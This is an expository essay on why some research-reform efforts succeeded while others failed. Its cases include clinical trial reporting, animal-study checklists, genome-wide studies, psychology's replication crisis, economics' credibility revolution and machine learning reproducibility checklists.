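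DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, judged compliance poor and not improving, and blamed a probable lack of enforcement. Even counting late reports, sponsors had posted results for only 64% of the trials they examined, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*. In 2026 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. An independent tracker's figure was 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% missing in 2020, but many of the older trials have since had years to report late.

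In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report trial results. Most had probably never heard from the agency about this duty before, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had proposed the reminders, counted only eight formal warning letters and no fines since the law took effect. It blames the law's poor drafting, which forces staff to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies. The FDA sent two more warning letters in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

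Compliance has also been poor in Europe. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites a study in which half of Europe's medicine trials broke a new transparency law. The agency announced measures in July 2026, a month after 20 health groups wrote to it. In France, researchers registered results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials that ended in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Hiding bad news about a product cannot explain the lower public-sector figure. TranspariMED's explanation is that academics gain nothing for their careers by reporting a treatment that failed. For the same reason, few machine learning researchers write up a method that did not beat the record.

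### A checklist that nobody checked

Papers on animal experiments often leave out basic facts, such as whether the researchers assigned the animals to groups at random. Experiments without such precautions tend to report larger effects. In 2010 a British working group published the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what papers on animal research should contain. Many journals endorsed them, but reporting improved little.

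Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a journal could improve compliance by requesting a completed checklist. They assigned papers to the intervention at random, which avoids the weakness of Kaplan and Irvin's design.

1. Between March and June 2015, staff at the online journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 new manuscripts on animal research into two groups.
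2. They handled 844 manuscripts as usual. They told the authors of the other 845 to fill in the ARRIVE checklist, stating the page on which each item appeared, before review could begin.
3. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that an experiment was under way.
4. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained readers scored each one on about 100 questions without knowing its group, and a third settled disagreements.

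No manuscript in either group complied fully. The typical paper met 36.8% of the items that applied to it in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. Authors who received the checklist were more likely to describe the animals' living conditions, such as lighting and food (74.1%, compared with 52.1%). They were hardly more likely to report whether the people measuring the results knew which animals were treated (19.2%, compared with 18.8%). The checklist also added about three days to each paper's time in the editorial office.

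Full compliance with 38 items was a very demanding goal, and a shorter list might have done better. In an unplanned comparison, authors with the checklist were more likely to state whether they had used random assignment (41.5% versus 29.1%), but on average little changed.

The journal described the checklist as compulsory, but its staff never compared the answers with the manuscripts, so authors could satisfy it by filling in the form. Thirty-one accepted papers in the checklist group had no completed checklist. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found the same weakness in 250 papers from 2018. Of these, 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE and none came close. Few papers included a checklist, and the answers did not always match the text.

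Hair and colleagues contrast their result with results from ten *Nature* journals, which made a different checklist compulsory and involved editors heavily. Reporting improved more at those journals than at similar ones. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that the editors' work mattered more than the checklist.

### Guessing at genes

Like machine learning researchers who compare their methods with weak baselines, geneticists could easily get publishable results that meant little. Most common diseases run partly in families, and until the mid-2000s researchers often looked for the genes responsible through candidate-gene studies. A team picked a gene that seemed biologically relevant, then compared how often one variant of it occurred in patients and in healthy people. For depression, an obvious choice was the gene for the serotonin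 transporter, the protein on which many antidepressants act.

Reported links between genetic variants and diseases seldom held up when researchers retested them. In 2002 the geneticist Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 links that researchers had tested at least three times, and found that only six had replicated consistently. Findings on depression were also inconsistent. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a literature search returned more than 1,500 articles, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes, often with conflicting results. Even analyses that pooled the studies disagreed. Of five that examined the same serotonin transporter variant, three found a significant link with depression and two did not.

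Small samples were the main reason. One of those analyses, which combined 39 studies, estimated that the variant raises the odds of depression by 9%. With n patients and n healthy people, the standard error of such an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

where p is how common the variant is, here 0.43. For a study with 200 people in each group that comes to 0.14, so the result is significant only if the measured increase in the odds is at least about 32%, more than three times the supposed true effect. The study has about a 9% chance of getting there. It would need about 4,300 patients and as many healthy people for an 80% chance.

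Suppose that one guess in a hundred is right, and that researchers run 1,000 studies of this size. Ten of them test a real effect, and about one of those is significant. The other 990 test nothing real, and about 50 of them are significant by luck. Only about one positive result in fifty is then real, even without questionable research practices. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) notes that researchers in the older studies could also try several outcomes and analyses. This makes false positives even more common.

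### How genome-wide studies replaced them

In the mid-2000s, companies began selling chips that read several hundred thousand common variants from one DNA sample. Researchers could then run genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the whole genome without first guessing which ones matter. Testing that many variants at the usual 5% threshold would have produced tens of thousands of false results. Testing all common variants amounts to about a million independent tests, so geneticists divided 0.05 by a million and adopted 5 × 10⁻⁸ as their threshold for a discovery.

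That threshold made small studies nearly useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting a variant that raises the odds of a disease by 9%, a team would need about 22,000 patients and as many healthy people. No single laboratory had that many, so groups pooled their samples. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British group, published a study that compared about 14,000 patients, each with one of seven diseases, with the same 3,000 healthy people.

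Journals reinforced the change. *Nature Genetics* had asked for large samples and independent replication in 1999, but candidate-gene studies continued. Once genotyping chips were available, editors could reject a small study and its authors would still have another way to study the disease. In 2012 *Behavior Genetics* announced that it would normally consider candidate-gene studies only if they met strict conditions, including a well-powered replication.

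The new method quickly replaced the old one, according to *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, but at first it found nothing reliable for depression. In 2013 a consortium pooled about 9,200 patients and 9,500 healthy people, and no variant passed the threshold. Under the old rules, the researchers could have published some of the strongest signals as discoveries, but instead they collected more data. In 2018 a study of about 135,000 patients and 345,000 other people identified 44 regions of the genome linked to depression.

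A year later, Richard Border and colleagues tested the old depression genes directly, examining 18 of the most studied in samples ranging from about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They tried several definitions of depression and checked the popular idea that some variants matter only in people who have suffered abuse or hardship. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* summarises the result as little evidence for any of the genes. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

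By 2019, however, most of the field had already moved on. The most thorough refutation of the candidate-gene method came more than a decade after its replacement, so it cannot have caused the change. It did not end the use of the method either. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) drew on studies published between 2012 and 2019. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, by a team in Pakistan, found no link and recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. Chips are cheap for a large consortium, but a small laboratory without thousands of patients may still find it easier to study six genes.

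### Gatekeepers, replacements and visible violations

A gatekeeper is a journal, funder or regulator that can refuse something researchers need. Each of these reforms had one, at least on paper.

| Reform | Gatekeeper | Cheaper replacement method | How the gatekeeper could spot a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 11 leading journals, together | None, but registering takes little work | At a glance: no registration number | Registrations surged by the deadline |
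| Reporting planned outcomes | The same journals, reluctant to act | None | One to seven hours per trial | 87% of trials had a discrepancy |
| US results law | A regulator that has imposed no fines | None | A search through each trial's files | 21.5% to 29.6% of results missing |
| ARRIVE checklist | One journal that did not check the answers | None | About 100 questions per paper | No paper complied fully |
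| Genome-wide studies | Leading genetics journals | Genotyping chips | At a glance: sample size and threshold | Replaced most candidate-gene studies |

A cheaper method was not essential, since trial registration succeeded without one. In both clear successes, a gatekeeper refused papers that broke the rule, and anyone could spot a violation by reading the paper. None of the other reforms had both features. Five cases chosen because people wrote about them cannot prove a rule, and the successes may have had other advantages, such as public alarm about hidden drug trials.

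The replacement method seems to have mattered most where journals had little power to force change. Genetics journals never set a joint deadline, and researchers could always find somewhere to publish a small study. Most adopted the new method anyway, because it produced discoveries that other groups could confirm and each contributing laboratory could share the credit. Trial registration offered researchers no such reward, so it depended far more on journals' threat to reject unregistered trials.

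Registration also has the advantage of happening before researchers know the result. They give up only the freedom to change their minds, and the rule does not threaten any finding they already have. (Psychologists later extended this idea with registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist.) The letters from Goldacre's team arrived after the papers were in print, when both authors and editors had published work to defend.

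## What changed research practice in psychology and economics?

Small samples undermined the search for candidate genes, and psychologists had heard the same complaint about their own studies since 1962. That year Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, published estimates of the statistical power of the studies in one leading journal's 1960 volume, or how likely each was to detect a real effect.

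Suppose that a course really does raise people's scores on a memory test by 5 points, and that scores vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 10. Cohen called an effect of this size, half a standard deviation, "medium". A researcher teaches the course to 30 people and compares them with 30 others. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

10 × √(2/30) ≈ 2.6 points

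The measured gap has to be about twice that, or 5.2 points, to count as significant. Since the true gap is only 5 points, the study's power is 48%, meaning it will miss the gap slightly more often than not. With 64 people in each group, the power would be 80%, the level Cohen recommended.

In Cohen's survey, the average power to detect a medium effect was 48% as well. Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers do find. If journals print only significant results, the average published gap for the memory course will be about 7 points instead of 5. Vankelecom, Schacht and colleagues (2025) call this exaggeration the winner's curse in *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*.

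### A famous warning that changed nothing

Psychologists knew about Cohen's work. References to his handbook on choosing sample sizes rose from 4 in 1971 to 214 in 1987, and he later counted 13 computer programs that did the calculation. But in *Do studies of statistical power have an effect on the power of studies?*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989) found that the same journal's median power to detect a medium effect had fallen from 46% to 37% by its 1984 volume. Only 2 of the 64 experiments in that volume mentioned power, and none estimated it.

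Power declined because psychologists had begun to set a stricter significance threshold when they ran several tests at once, as geneticists later did. A stricter threshold lowers power unless the sample grows too, so this reform made Cohen's problem worse.

Statistical power was slightly better in three journals from 1982. *Statistical Power of Psychological Research* (Rossi, 1990) put it at 57% for medium effects but only 17% for small ones. Vankelecom and colleagues cite a more recent analysis of nearly 8,000 papers that used the effects researchers had found instead of Cohen's categories. Median power was about 36%, and only 8% of the studies had adequate power.

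The example of SacreBLEU suggests that a critique does better when it comes with a tool. Cohen's critique came with several, but researchers who used them often found that they needed to recruit at least twice as many people. A researcher who ignored this could run two small studies for the same money and publish whichever one worked. Laboratories that did so would have published more than careful ones, as happened in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

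### Editors who acted alone

Other critics wanted researchers to report confidence intervals. In the memory example, they would report the measured gap of 6 points with an interval from about 1 to 11. Readers could then see how imprecise the estimate is, which they couldn't tell from the word "significant" alone.

In the mid-1980s Kenneth Rothman, an editor at the *American Journal of Public Health*, told authors to remove every reference to statistical significance from their papers. The share of articles with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. But *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (Fidler, Thomason and colleagues, 2004) describes the compliance as superficial, since very few authors referred to the intervals when discussing their results.

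In psychology, efforts to replace significance tests had little lasting effect. Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* in the mid-1990s, strongly encouraged contributors to use graphs with error bars instead. In *Reform of statistical inference in psychology* (2004), Finch, Cumming and colleagues examined 696 of the journal's articles. They found that the share with such graphs rose to 47% under Loftus and then declined, while nearly all articles kept using the tests. Two other editors tried similar policies. The American Psychological Association's task force issued guidelines in 1999, but these also seem to have had little effect. In 2003, 98% of the empirical articles in ten leading psychology journals used significance tests.

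Medical researchers had heard the same critique, and in the same year about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported confidence intervals. Fidler (2006), in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, points out that many medical journals changed their policies at about the same time, with the support of the ICMJE. An author who disliked Loftus's advice, by contrast, could send the next paper to another journal. Fidler also notes that a medical textbook with its own software followed almost at once, while comparable textbooks for psychologists took about another fifteen years.

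Fidler also blames the reformers, who had hardly tested whether people understand confidence intervals any better than significance tests. In one experiment, 44% of students who saw a weak study's nonsignificant result took it as evidence of no effect, compared with 18% of those who saw the same result as an interval. But in another, only 22% of 180 students could pick out the correct description of a confidence interval. Researchers don't necessarily do better. The statistics blog Data Colada looked at ten articles whose software printed intervals by default, and all ten used the intervals only to decide whether a result was significant.

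### What changed after 2011

In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem, a well-known Cornell psychologist, that seemed to show people can sense future events. Bem had used ordinary methods, and many readers concluded that those methods must be at fault, according to *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* (2025). Independent teams failed to replicate the results. Around the same time, Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, admitted to inventing data.

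Also in 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily honest researchers could reach false conclusions. They ran a real experiment and reported a statistically significant finding that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger. They got this result by measuring many things but reporting only some, and by checking the results as they went along to decide when to stop. In their simulations, combining four such practices raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 61%.

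The new criticism embarrassed psychologists in a way that Cohen's had not. Cohen had complained that they were missing real effects, and those misses went unnoticed. Now the complaint was that the journals might be full of effects that did not exist, and psychologists had to wonder whether their own published findings were real.

Larger samples had also become cheaper. Psychologists had begun to recruit people through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where several hundred people will fill in a questionnaire within a day or so for small payments. The median sample in social psychology was about 80 to 100 people between 2004 and 2014 and has since risen to about 250, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. Samples also grew by 50 to 100% in a decade in fields where recruitment costs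 more, such as developmental and clinical psychology, so cheap recruitment probably explains much of the change but not all of it.

The third factor was a group of mostly younger psychologists willing to organise. The most prominent, Brian Nosek of the University of Virginia, co-founded the Center for Open Science in 2013 with foundation money. The center runs a free website where researchers can store data and register their study plans. Earlier critics had published articles and moved on, but this group had a staff and a budget.

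### A hundred studies run again

Psychologists had little incentive to repeat one another's studies. Few did so, and editors and reviewers often recommended against publishing the replications, according to *Registered Reports*, an article proposing a remedy. Nosek's best-known project therefore divided the work among volunteers and combined their results into one large paper. At a press conference quoted by the British Psychological Society, Nosek said the volunteers "would receive little individual credit".

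In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of 100 replications by 270 contributors. Starting in November 2011, teams chose articles from the 2008 issues of three leading journals and usually repeated each article's last experiment. They asked the original authors for materials and comments, registered their plans publicly, and then collected new data.

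| | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Significant results | 97% | 36% |
| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the 97 significant results should have come up again.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the replications differed too much from the original studies. One study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. The objection was reasonable, so another group tested it by taking ten replications whose designs the original authors had not endorsed, revising them with expert review, and running both versions in many laboratories. The revised versions did hardly any better, with a median correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the unrevised ones and 0.37 in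 the original studies.

The project had other limits. Teams tended to choose cheap, simple studies, and a sample of three journals from one year can't represent a whole discipline. But the 36% figure was memorable, and psychologists could not easily dismiss a result that so many of their colleagues had produced.

### Registered reports, badges and registered plans

In a registered report, authors submit their question and method before collecting any data. Reviewers suggest changes, and the journal promises to publish the article if the authors follow the plan, so they no longer need a positive result to get published.

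*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from the choice of topics, since researchers may use the format for ideas they doubt, and more than half of the registered reports were replications. But even among the registered reports that tested new ideas, the share was only 50%. This is the clearest difference any of the reforms has produced, though researchers weren't randomly assigned to the format.

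Badges require less work from authors. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on articles whose authors had shared their data. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share of its articles with open data had risen from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015, while the share at similar journals without badges had not changed. Anisa Rowhani-Farid and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal. They offered authors a badge for sharing data on 80 articles and made no offer on another 80. Authors shared two datasets in each group.

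The trial has the better design, but with four datasets in all it could not have detected a modest effect. Patient records are also harder to share than questionnaire answers. *Psychological Science* had introduced other rules along with its badges, so both studies' findings may be correct. A badge may encourage authors who are already inclined to share at a journal whose editor clearly wants them to, but have no effect elsewhere.

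The most common reform is preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their plan before they see the data, as medical researchers do for trials. No reviewer has to approve the plan, which makes preregistration quicker than a registered report and easier to get around. The best evidence on how well it works comes from *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026). With 67 independent teams, they checked 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025.

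About three quarters of the articles included a preregistered study. Of these 50, 42 (84%) departed from the plan, and 17 of the 42 disclosed none of the departures. Many plans also left room for later choices. Fewer than half explained how the authors would clean the data, and just over half named the control variables, the other factors the analysis would adjust for. Some researchers file a plan and never publish the study.

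Preregistration and open data are also far more common in *Psychological Science* than in the field as a whole. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 psychology articles from 2022 and found a preregistration for 7% and openly available data for 14%.

### Has psychology become more reliable?

One sign that research practice in psychology has changed comes from *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025), which covers 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024. Bogdan measured the share of each article's significant results that only barely passed the threshold, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. This share falls as statistical power rises. With 80% power, about 26% of significant results should land in that range, and with Cohen's 48%, nearly half. The share fell in every branch of psychology. In *'A Big Win'*,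 a news story in Science, Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University who was not involved, called the study thorough and consistent with other signs of improvement.

After half a century, researchers had started to act on Cohen's advice. Vankelecom and colleagues found that the share of articles reporting a power calculation rose from 9.5% in 2015–2016 to 30% in 2020–2021. They also cite a study that found inadequate power in six of nine leading social psychology journals in 2011 and in only one in 2019.

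Stronger p-values do not prove that findings are true, however. A direct test would repeat recent studies, but the largest recent replication project, funded by DARPA, used older ones. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About half of the papers replicated (49.3% overall and 49.0% in psychology), and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate did not change significantly with the year of publication, but most of the papers appeared before the reforms had spread far.

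The replication rate also depends on how researchers define success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the results ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A reanalysis of the same data, *Evaluation of replication success* (2026), concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. When the reanalysis combined the two studies and corrected for bias, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs showed some effect. The rate can also vary by country. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025) tested 35 hypotheses and reported rates from 56% in the United States, where most of the original studies took place, to 41% in India.

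The most favourable evidence for the reforms came from a 2023 paper by a group that included Nosek. The group reported that new findings from four laboratories using large samples and preregistration had replicated 86% of the time. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the group had not preregistered the analysis behind its main claim.

### How economists changed their research designs

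Edward Leamer gave economists a warning like Cohen's in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983). Economists could seldom run experiments, so they looked for causes by fitting equations to records of wages, prices or crimes, with extra variables to adjust for other differences between people or places. Leamer objected that they tried many equations and published the one they liked, and wrote that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously". As an example, Leamer used one set of American data to estimate whether executions deter murder. Executions appeared to reduce or increase murders depending on which variables a researcher considered relevant.

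Leamer proposed reporting how much the answer changes across all the reasonable equations. In a 2010 article on what they called the credibility revolution, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke wrote that economics had become much more credible, mostly because of better research designs rather than Leamer's remedy. Researchers looked for situations in which chance or a change in the rules had created something like an experiment.

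A study by David Card and Alan Krueger is the standard example. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the increase, and compared how the average number of workers per restaurant changed (counting part-timers as half).

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
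| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

The estimated effect of the higher wage is 0.59 − (−2.16), or about 2.75 more workers per restaurant, whereas textbook theory predicted fewer. The calculation depends on one main assumption, that employment in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania if the wage had stayed the same. The economists David Neumark and William Wascher disputed the finding using payroll records, and the argument went on for years. But readers could see what was in dispute, which was rarely possible when a study relied on a long list of control variables.

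Economists had also seen the older approach fail a test. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that had chosen its participants at random, so its real effect on earnings was known. He replaced the randomly chosen comparison group with people from ordinary surveys and applied the standard equations. Many of the estimates were far from the real effect.

The new designs spread because they advanced the careers of economists who used them. A young economist who found a good natural experiment had a paper that colleagues would believe and discuss. In 2021, Card and Angrist shared the Nobel prize in economics with Guido Imbens, a theorist of these methods. Leamer's remedy offered no such reward, because it would only have shown how fragile an author's result was.

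However, the new designs did not stop researchers from choosing flattering results. In 2020 Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and found suspiciously many just past the significance threshold, especially in studies using instrumental variables, one of the popular new designs. They found no sign of improvement over time. In the project by Tyner and colleagues, 42.5% of economics papers held up, but the sample was only 24 papers, so the true rate could easily be as high as psychology's.

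### Running the code before publication

Economists have gone further than psychologists in one respect. For years the *American Economic Review*, the American Economic Association's leading journal, expected authors to share their data on request. In 2003 Bruce McCullough and Hrishikesh Vinod reported that half of the authors in one issue had not complied. The journal then required authors to post their data and code, but nobody at the journal ran the code.

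Posting files did not guarantee that they worked. In 2015 two economists at US government agencies, Andrew Chang and Phillip Li, tried to reproduce 67 papers from 13 journals and succeeded with 22 without the authors' help. Some of those journals had no sharing rule, so the figure is better evidence about the field than about any one policy.

In 2018 the association appointed Lars Vilhuber, an economist at Cornell, as its first data editor. Since 2019 its journals have accepted empirical papers on condition that they pass a check by his team. The team runs the code where it can get the data, compares the output with the paper's tables, and sends the authors a list of problems that they must fix before publication. Authors have good reason to cooperate, because the journal has already decided that it wants the paper.

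*Management Science*, a business journal with many economists among its authors, adopted a similar policy in 2019. Miloš Fišar and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 of its articles. Before the policy, 12% of authors shared their materials, and reviewers could largely reproduce 55% of those papers. Under the policy, they could reproduce more than 95% of papers when they had the data and suitable computers. Counting papers with inaccessible data or other obstacles as failures lowers the rate to 68%. Private company records will remain an obstacle to reproducing results.

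In 2024, Brodeur, who runs the Institute for Replication, and many colleagues reported on 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They fully reproduced more than 85% by running the authors' code, but found coding errors in about a quarter. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, about 70% of the results held up. At *Psychological Science*, Brodeur and colleagues fully reproduced 58.2% of articles from the authors' final datasets and 28.4% from the raw data, though the two projects are not strictly comparable. They want the psychology journal to ask for data and code while a paper is still under revision.

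Code that runs correctly can still contain a doubtful choice, which was Leamer's original point. For a 2026 *Nature* project, more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data from 100 papers in economics, psychology and related fields. Only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original effect size, and 74% reached the same conclusion, according to a summary by the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), *Same Data, Divergent Results*. A data editor cannot detect this kind of disagreement, because all of those analyses might run without error.

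### Rewards, refusals and objections

| Change | Cost to researchers | What they gained | Who could insist on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate power, before 2011 | Often twice as many participants | Nothing a reviewer noticed | In practice, nobody | Median power fell between 1960 and 1984 |
| Confidence intervals in psychology | Little | Nothing a reviewer noticed | One editor at a time | Faded when the editor left |
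| Larger samples, after 2011 | Little, if participants were online | More citations and better journals | Reviewers and editors | Social psychology's median more than doubled |
| Registered reports | A round of review before starting | Publication whatever the result | Journals that offer them | Far fewer positive results, but few authors use them |
| Natural experiments | New skills, and a search for a suitable case | Prestige | Reviewers at leading journals | Became standard in much of economics |
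| Code checks in economics | Time spent tidying files | Final acceptance | The data editor | Most papers reproduce when the data are available |

Confidence intervals in psychology, like significance tests in machine translation, took little effort and still faded. The changes that lasted either benefited researchers or were enforced by journals that rejected papers without them, when no other journal of equal standing would accept those papers. Psychology after 2011 is the hardest case to interpret because the scandals, the cheap samples and the organisers all arrived within a few years. Nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether two of the three would have been enough.

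The reformers also met resistance. In a draft column in 2016, Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, accused some critics of "methodological terrorism" for attacking colleagues on social media. In economics, James Heckman and Angus Deaton objected that researchers were choosing questions because a neat experiment was available, and neglecting important questions that had none. Leamer still wanted economists to show how much their answers depended on their assumptions.

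Others worry that strict rules will harm slow or expensive research. Vallesi (2025), in *Credibility revolution*, accepts the reforms as necessary but wants to protect creativity and enthusiasm from them. Bogdan's figures give this worry some support, since researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest p-values, and their preference for laborious, costly and subtle topics explains about two thirds of that pattern. A memory experiment may need many trials per person and a second visit on another day, which is hard to arrange online. A journal that simply demanded large samples would therefore favour questionnaires.

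## Which reforms have taken hold in machine learning, and which remain untried?

Machine learning researchers have tried some version of nearly every reform that changed medicine, psychology or economics, though often on a small scale. They have built tools, conference organisers have written checklists and opened tracks for critical work, and a few workshops have accepted papers that did not yet have results. What authors had to do varied widely from one reform to another, and so did uptake.

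### Tools that save work

SacreBLEU, the standard program for scoring translations, takes almost no effort to use. Given a file of translations and the name of a public test set, it fetches the human translations and prints the score. Researchers used to do these steps themselves, so the tool saved them work and removed a source of error. That probably explains why about half of translation papers soon mentioned it, while calls to test for significance or give up BLEU had little effect.

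In 2020 Weihua Hu and colleagues released the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), which did something similar for graph learning. Its software downloads each dataset, already divided into training and test data, and computes the score. Authors who want the publicity of a place on its leaderboard must run their method with ten random seeds, report the mean and standard deviation, and link to their code. OGB may have helped make reporting standard deviations more common in graph learning, but it did not replace the small, discredited datasets, because authors can use both.

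A third tool, rliable, comes from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, often on video games. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined prominent papers from the previous six years and concluded that many of the new methods were not the improvements claimed. They released rliable with this critique. Suppose a method's scores on eight games, where 1 is human level, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 12. The mean is 1.9, almost entirely because of one game. The package instead drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which gives 0.45. It also estimates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the runs.

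NeurIPS gave Agarwal's paper an award, but it would take a count like the one for SacreBLEU to show how many authors follow its advice. Adoption may well be slower, because SacreBLEU replaced a step that authors already had to do, whereas rliable adds one, and its intervals may overlap and turn a win into a tie.

### What the checklists changed

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that the organisers of NeurIPS started in 2019. They asked researchers to release the code for accepted papers, recruited volunteers to reproduce published results, and required every author to fill in a checklist. Authors had to state, for example, whether they had described their computing equipment or defined their error bars, but they did not have to do these things.

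The share of final NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but it also reached 67% in 2019 at ICML, which had no checklist that year. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The table gives the average yearly change, in percentage points, in the share of papers that reported each item. NeurIPS made its checklist compulsory in 2019, while ICLR added only an optional reproducibility statement in 2022.

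| Item | NeurIPS, 2014–2018 | NeurIPS, 2019–2024 | ICLR, 2014–2021 | ICLR, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | +5.0 | +4.9 | +4.9 | 0.0 |
| Computing equipment | +0.8 | +11.7 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Experimental setup | −0.8 | +3.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Split into training and test data | +0.3 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | +1.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |

The checklist did not speed up code sharing at NeurIPS, but it probably did get authors to name their hardware. ICML saw a similar jump in hardware reporting after it adopted a checklist in 2023. AAAI, a broader artificial intelligence conference, saw hardly any increase, although it also requires a checklist. Naming a graphics card takes one line and cannot make a method look worse. Releasing code takes more work, but it attracts users, so authors have a reason to do it without a rule.

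Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. The rise in sharing is well documented, but this estimate is a guess. They assumed that 86% of papers with open code and data are reproducible and 33% of those with open data alone, and did not rerun any papers. The 2024 figure is therefore roughly 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33. Those rates come from an earlier test of 22 papers, in which 6 of 7 papers with open code and data and 5 of 15 with open data alone were reproduced. With only 7 papers, the true rate for the first group could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

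Authors' checklist answers do not always match their papers. In 2019, about 40% of authors told NeurIPS that they had submitted code for review, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those papers, though they may have missed some links. *Position*, a September 2026 paper on verifying results, reports public code for around 50% of papers at five conferences. This is well below Coakley and colleagues' 69%, and many of the links did not lead to a working repository. An earlier inspection, cited in *Position*, found public code for only 20% of the 2024 papers at three of those conferences.

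Conferences on language technology adopted a reproducibility checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge examined 10,405 completed checklists in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023). Authors reported eight of the ten items more often than a hand check of 50 papers from 2018 had found them, but their answers barely changed over the next year. Papers with more items ticked were more likely to be accepted, although those with every item ticked did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors who ticked every item did so without looking.

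In 2025, EMNLP published authors' answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist, a reform that had been recommended to make authors more accountable. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied the checklists of 3,214 papers, each with 23 questions. Where authors had answered "no", 44.9% of their explanations were very brief or missing. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions, such as saying that a study used no human participants and then answering questions about them. Publication may have improved the answers somewhat, but there is no earlier figure to compare, and it did not ensure careful answers.

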